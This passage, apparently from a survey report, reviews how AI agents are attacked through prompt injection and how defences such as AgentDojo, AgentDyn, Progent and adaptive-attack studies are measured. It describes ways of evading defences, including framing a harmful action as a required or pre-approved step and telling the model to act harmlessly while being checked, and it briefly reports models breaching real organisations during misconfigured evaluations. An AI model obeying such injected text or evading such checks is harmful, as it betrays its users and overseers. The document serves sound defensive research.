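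Companies also have to agree on what the permissions mean. Reid and colleagues point out that two firms may use a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently. Each agent can then follow its own interpretation without any visible error, and an attacker could exploit the difference.

Withdrawing authority is harder than granting it, because later agents may hold permissions derived from the one the owner cancels. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checks its authority only at the start of a negotiation lasting several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The other company may already have acted on the deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

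A fresh check before the final commitment would have prevented this. Short-lived tokens also help, but only if agents cannot extend the authority by issuing new ones. If every token lasts an hour and each agent can issue a new one just before its own expires, a chain of four tokens could make the authority last almost four hours. A token should therefore expire no later than the one it came from.

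When an agent turns out to be compromised, *Agent-ZTA* uses the delegation path to decide which other agents to contain. Agents that received their authority through the compromised one lose that authority, while agents on unrelated branches can continue working. But cancelling a token does not remove text that the agent has already sent. If the assistant stored the false account number, the owner also has to repair the assistant's memory.

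### Labels and blame across company boundaries

Within one firm, the operator can require every agent to use the same labelling system. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) gives a small demonstration in which one agent read an untrusted instruction and sent it to another. The message went through a channel the defence controlled, so it kept its label and the defence blocked the second agent's critical call. The guarantee does not cover an agent that paraphrases the instruction and sends it through another channel.

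When agents belong to different companies, neither company can impose such a system alone, and a label may not mean the same thing to both. The supplier's software marks a statement as trusted based on the supplier's policies and evidence, which the owner's firm cannot inspect. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that sending another company a trust score without the evidence behind it is worse than sending nothing if the receiver simply believes it, and that a receiver unable to assess the score should refuse to act on it. Transferring such a judgement without the underlying data may be impossible in principle. Sharing the data could expose private emails, which the sending company could not take back.

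The same boundary between companies makes it hard to assign blame. If the bookkeeping agent pays the fraudster because the billing agent confirmed the payment, the owner's logs show a confirmation from the supplier, while the supplier's logs may show an ordinary answer to a customer. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared identity system, tamper-evident logs and signed records from each company. Signing commits each company to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that firms using different systems can't always make every agent in a chain sign its part.

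Even a complete record would not determine who bears the loss. The supplier might blame the owner's firm for paying without a phone call, and the owner might blame the supplier or the company that built the agent. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* calls for clearer chains of liability where no provider controls the whole workflow. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree in advance on how to settle such disputes and allow a cooling-off period before transactions become final.

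Until companies can exchange labels reliably, the bookkeeping agent can safely record only that the supplier's agent made a statement. Under its policy, the bookkeeping agent might accept that statement as evidence that an invoice is genuine, but still hold any payment to a new account until the owner has phoned the supplier.

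## Measuring whether an agent is secure

Developers usually cite a low attack success rate as evidence that a defence works. The rate may be low because the defence is strong, but it may also be low because the attacks were weak or the agent was not capable enough to carry them out. Many published rates come from the AgentDojo benchmark, so their meaning depends on what AgentDojo counts as a successful attack.

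### How AgentDojo scores an agent

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each simulation stores its inbox, calendar or list of transactions as data that the agent's tools can read and change. A test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The software plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read during the task.

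When the agent stops, ordinary code inspects the data. For user task $u$ and attacker's goal $g$, let $U(u,g)$ be 1 if the agent did the user's task without harmful side effects, and let $A(u,g)$ be 1 if it did what the attacker wanted. Otherwise each is 0. Over $N$ cases,

$$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,g)} U(u,g), \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,g)} A(u,g)$$

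A third score, benign utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code rather than a language model to judge the results because text that hijacks the agent might hijack that model too.

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and it pairs each task with every goal in the same simulation. The banking simulation, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which make 144 test cases. All the simulations together have 629 test cases.

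In the original AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Weaker ones often obeyed the injected text but failed to carry out the attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that can't carry it out. An attack can also fail to achieve its goal but still disrupt the user's task, which the attack success rate doesn't measure. Most models in the 2024 tests lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

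### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Debenedetti and colleagues expected other researchers to extend AgentDojo with attacks aimed at each new defence, because it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Many studies nevertheless use the attack that came with AgentDojo, a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Li, Wen and colleagues (*AgentDyn*, 2026) think developers have probably trained many newer models on this message. Such a model can get an excellent score by recognising that one message.

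A better test uses adaptive attacks, but researchers use "adaptive" in two ways. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls attackers defence-adaptive if they know how the defence works, and iterative-adaptive if they revise their attack after seeing the result of each attempt. An attacker who knows the design but gets only one try may do much worse than one who can try 200 times.

An adaptive attack can also fail because it is poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence based on further training, reports a test using a program that learns to write injections from its own successes. Against most of the models, the program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers declined to count these failures as evidence that their defence was robust.

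### Twelve defences against determined attackers

In the best-known adaptive study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Their attacks all follow one loop, which produces candidate texts, scores what each one achieves and uses the best to produce the next batch. They ran it in four ways:

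- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes to the text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most successful texts over many generations.
- Human red-teaming, in which people look for attacks by hand, took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

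The table gives the success rate of the automated attack that Nasr and colleagues report for each defence, in percent.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised warning to the prompt | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
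| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96 |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters text | Above 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filters text | Above 90 |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Above 90 |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Above 80 |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and compares its tool calls | 95 |

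RPO and Circuit Breakers protect against jailbreaks, and the others against prompt injection. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted. That accuracy was about as high as with no defence.

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Meta SecAlign had let through 2%. Many of the new attacks presented the harmful action as a step needed to finish the user's task, so a reminder of that task didn't help, and filters had nothing obviously hostile to detect. Against MELON, 76% of attacks succeeded even when the attacker knew nothing about the defense. The rate rose to 95% when an attacker who knew the design also told the model to behave harmlessly during the second run.

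The competitors together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the search attack broke 69% of them. The program therefore missed attacks that people could find, though this compares hundreds of people with a single program.

Readers can't use the percentages to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, the filter's confidence score, which an outsider may not see. None of the twelve defences checks tool calls against a policy outside the model, so the study doesn't show how Progent or CaMeL would have done.

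### Progent under an adaptive attack

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tried one such attack on Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The attack targets the language model that writes and updates Progent's policy. It describes the harmful action as a routine, pre-approved step to try to get the model to add the necessary tool to the policy.

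Narisetty and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They tested it on the first eight user tasks in three of AgentDojo's four simulations, and ran the whole test three times. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Simulation | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
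| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent withstood the adaptive attack, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the agent less likely to follow it. They wrote the attack by hand and didn't use a program to improve it.

The office tasks also lower all three averages. The small model ignored every injection in those tasks even without Progent, apparently because most of them only involved reading and summarising. Without the office tasks, the averages would be about 39%, 6% and 4%.

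The results varied little between runs, but every run used the same cases, so this consistency doesn't show how Progent would do on new ones. There were only 40 cases (eight Slack tasks times five attacker's goals), so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of fewer than three cases per run. Utility under attack also fell, from 45.2% without Progent to 27.1% with it, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

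Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds similar defences, and their paper had not gone through peer review. They say the result is consistent with policies being harder to beat than filters but doesn't establish that they are. They also didn't test an attack that uses only tools the policy already allows.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

AgentDojo may also overstate the performance of defences that restrict the agent to a plan. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. The simulations also contain few instructions that the agent should follow, so a defence loses little by ignoring them all.

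AgentDyn has 60 user tasks covering shopping, GitHub and daily life. All of them require new planning during the task, and each includes at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average and give the agent about 33 tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, 12 as leaving the action open and 30 as leaving a parameter open.

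The table gives the percentages for GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a model in its own right.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard 2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
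| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. Li and colleagues blame its fixed program, which can't respond to what the agent finds. Missing policies may also have contributed. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, which is why *AutoDojo* left it out of its own AgentDyn tests. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25.0% of tasks when nobody attacked. DRIFT probably kept more of its usefulness because it has a second component that can approve departures from its initial plan.

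Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask would have failed. The results therefore don't show how well these defences work when the user answers questions.

AgentDyn tests usefulness better than it tests security, because its attacks are fixed and Li and colleagues call them relatively weak against the latest models. Those attacks succeed 9% of the time against Meta SecAlign, which looks like the best compromise in the table, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time on AgentDojo.

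### Putting a price on lost usefulness

Whether a defence is worth its cost depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Suppose a completed task is worth $V$ to the owner, a successful attack costs $L$, and a share $a$ of tasks contain an attack. With benign utility $B$, utility under attack $B'$ and attack success rate $S$, the expected value of a task is

$$V\big[(1-a)B + aB'\big] - aSL$$

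Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack. With the AgentDyn figures for GPT-4o, DRIFT is then better than no defence only if a successful attack does more than about 630 times as much harm as a completed task does good. The loss of usefulness would be hard to justify for an assistant that looks up opening hours, but one that pays invoices could easily lose that much in a single fraudulent transfer.

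The result may be inaccurate because nobody has a reliable figure for $a$, and $S$ comes from a benchmark's attacks. The calculation also treats a failed task as harmless, which is wrong if the owner misses a deadline because of it.

### Many attempts at one agent

A benchmark usually gives the attacker one try per case. For $k$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

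$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Anthropic has published results from tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, as a coding agent against an adaptive attacker from the security company Gray Swan. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

The shortfall is notable because an adaptive attacker should improve with practice, which would push the figures above the prediction. The likeliest explanation is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose 37% of them resist every attempt, and each attempt on the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. Then

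$$P_k = 0.63\,(1 - 0.925^k)$$

which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, very close to all three figures.

That doesn't prove the explanation, since a model with two adjustable numbers can often fit three results. The attacker may instead have kept repeating similar ideas. If 37% of the scenarios really are immune, a thousand attempts would do no better than a hundred, but if the attacker had only run out of ideas, a more inventive one could break the remaining scenarios.

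Either way, an owner can learn little about the risk from a persistent attacker from the single-attempt rate. In the model above, an attacker would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed in one of the weaker scenarios.

### What a score of zero can show

Even a test with no successful attacks leaves room for a fairly high success rate. The $3/n$ limit for audits of deleted data applies here too. It is the success rate $p$ at which $n$ independent trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no successes:

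$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

PACE's adaptive test had 30 targets, so this gives a bound of about 10%, close to the 11.4% that its developers, Li and colleagues, reported.

AgentDojo's 629 cases aren't independent, because they reuse the same 27 attacker goals, often with the same message around them. If they were independent, zero successes would give a bound of 0.5%. But if cases that share a goal tend to succeed or fail together, the real number of trials may be closer to 27, which would give a bound of about 11%.

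The bound doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, who can use attacks unlike those in the test. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, for example, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had several models attack Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model, in 100 scenarios.

Three weaker Gemini models, each used as the attacker, broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, although a second analysis gives one of them a success rate of 0.9%. From zero successes in 100 scenarios, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at 3%. When Gemini 4 Argon itself was the attacker, it broke 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. The defending model was the same throughout.

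### The newest figures from a developer

Kurakin and colleagues ran the attacking model as 16 agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see each other's best attempts. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which Gemini 4 Argon succeeded as the attacker.

| Defending model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
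| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks collected in Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The competition's participants wrote their attacks against other models, while the teams of agents could adjust theirs to the model they were attacking.

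The attacker also learned from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in about 65% of scenarios when its list of strategies stayed fixed, whether or not the list started empty. When it started with an empty list and could add each new successful strategy, it succeeded in 95%. Such learning is another way in which real attacks differ from independent trials.

The table doesn't show how often Google's products would fail, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safeguards outside the Gemini models and used invented scenarios that Gemini had helped to write. The attacker's goals were also harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as recording a blood pressure reading. A model might make those calls and still refuse to send money. An attack succeeded only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments.

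They also ran a smaller test with Google's outside safeguards switched on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6 within 25 attempts. An existing public attack program succeeded in 2. The safeguards may explain some of the difference from the table, but the attacker was also weaker, had fewer attempts and pursued harmful goals.

### Thousands of attacks that may be one attack

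Developers also train their models on collections of successful attacks. He et al. tested whether a larger collection makes a model safer. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B with 560 practice cases. PISmith broke 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282.

Next, they trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack absent from both collections. The most successful of the three worked 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection and 27.5% of the time against the other copy.

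He and colleagues think both tools kept reusing a few techniques, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both tools have a reward for variety, but it measures differences in wording rather than technique. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that the tool earned this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked and built a list of recurring techniques. They then used a language model to grade, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from an unrelated source. The score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20 as the tool found more attacks against Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's list stopped improving after the first two rounds. Their own tool, which gets a reward for new techniques, reached about 0.60. These scores are only a rough measure, because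 a language model did both the describing and the grading.

The evidence that training on more attacks makes a model less safe is weaker than the headline suggests, and weaker than the evidence that the tools repeat themselves. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the test had only 40 cases, so the two rates represent 19 and 11 cases. Simple attacks had also already broken these cases on the untrained model. When he and colleagues repeated the comparison in three other settings, the larger collection of attacks gave the worse result in two and the better result in one, each time by only one or two cases.

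Repeating the same attack techniques also makes a test result weaker statistical evidence. If a model resists 7,000 attacks that use ten techniques, the result may be closer to ten independent trials than to 7,000. Buyers would therefore benefit from asking developers how many techniques a test covered. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that researchers have no shared classification of injection techniques, so for now the answers would be hard to compare.

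### Long tasks and delayed harm

Even AgentDyn's seven steps are few for an agent that works for days. Small errors can add up over a long task. In Li and colleagues' tests, Progent's mistakes about permissions accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. A short benchmark would have ended before this happened.

Some harm also arises only from a combination of steps. Kurakin and colleagues cite an agent that lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is a routine job for an administrator, but together they lock the owner out of the files. Their test couldn't detect a sequence like this because they score only the model's next turn after it reads the injection.

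Checks that run when the agent stops have a similar gap. If the assistant saves the fraudster's account number but makes no payment, a check for stolen money records a failed attack. MemoryDojo runs for up to 60 sessions to catch such cases, but testers must still choose a last session, and harm after that isn't counted. They could count false records instead, but many of those never affect a payment.

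Combining long histories with adaptive attacks is expensive. Making 320 attempts at each of AgentDojo's 629 cases would take about 200,000 runs of the agent, or 12 million sessions if every run needed 60. Researchers already cut much smaller tests to reduce computing costs. Kurakin and colleagues used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and *AutoDojo* tested only two models on AgentDyn.

### Realistic tests that don't harm outsiders

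A simulation can be unrealistic in ways that change the result. In one AgentDojo task, the agent visits a website written by a woman named Dora, and the attacker's text is part of her page. Li and colleagues object that a defence can't distinguish an attack from something Dora wants. In AgentDyn, the attacker's text can appear only in the page's advertising banner, which outsiders can buy. Its pages use real HTML, and its GitHub emails come from GitHub's real address, so an agent can use what it knows about the world to judge a source.

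Testing on live services would be even more realistic, but the agent's mistakes could affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations.

Giving the attacker a harmless goal, as in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, reduces this danger. It also separates a model's ability to ignore injected text from its reluctance to do harm. But success rates for harmless goals don't carry over to harmful ones. In the original AgentDojo tests, attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing a login code. Testers could pursue harmful goals more safely with dummy accounts and a bank's test system, where payments move no real money, but they would still have to block every other route from the agent to the outside world.
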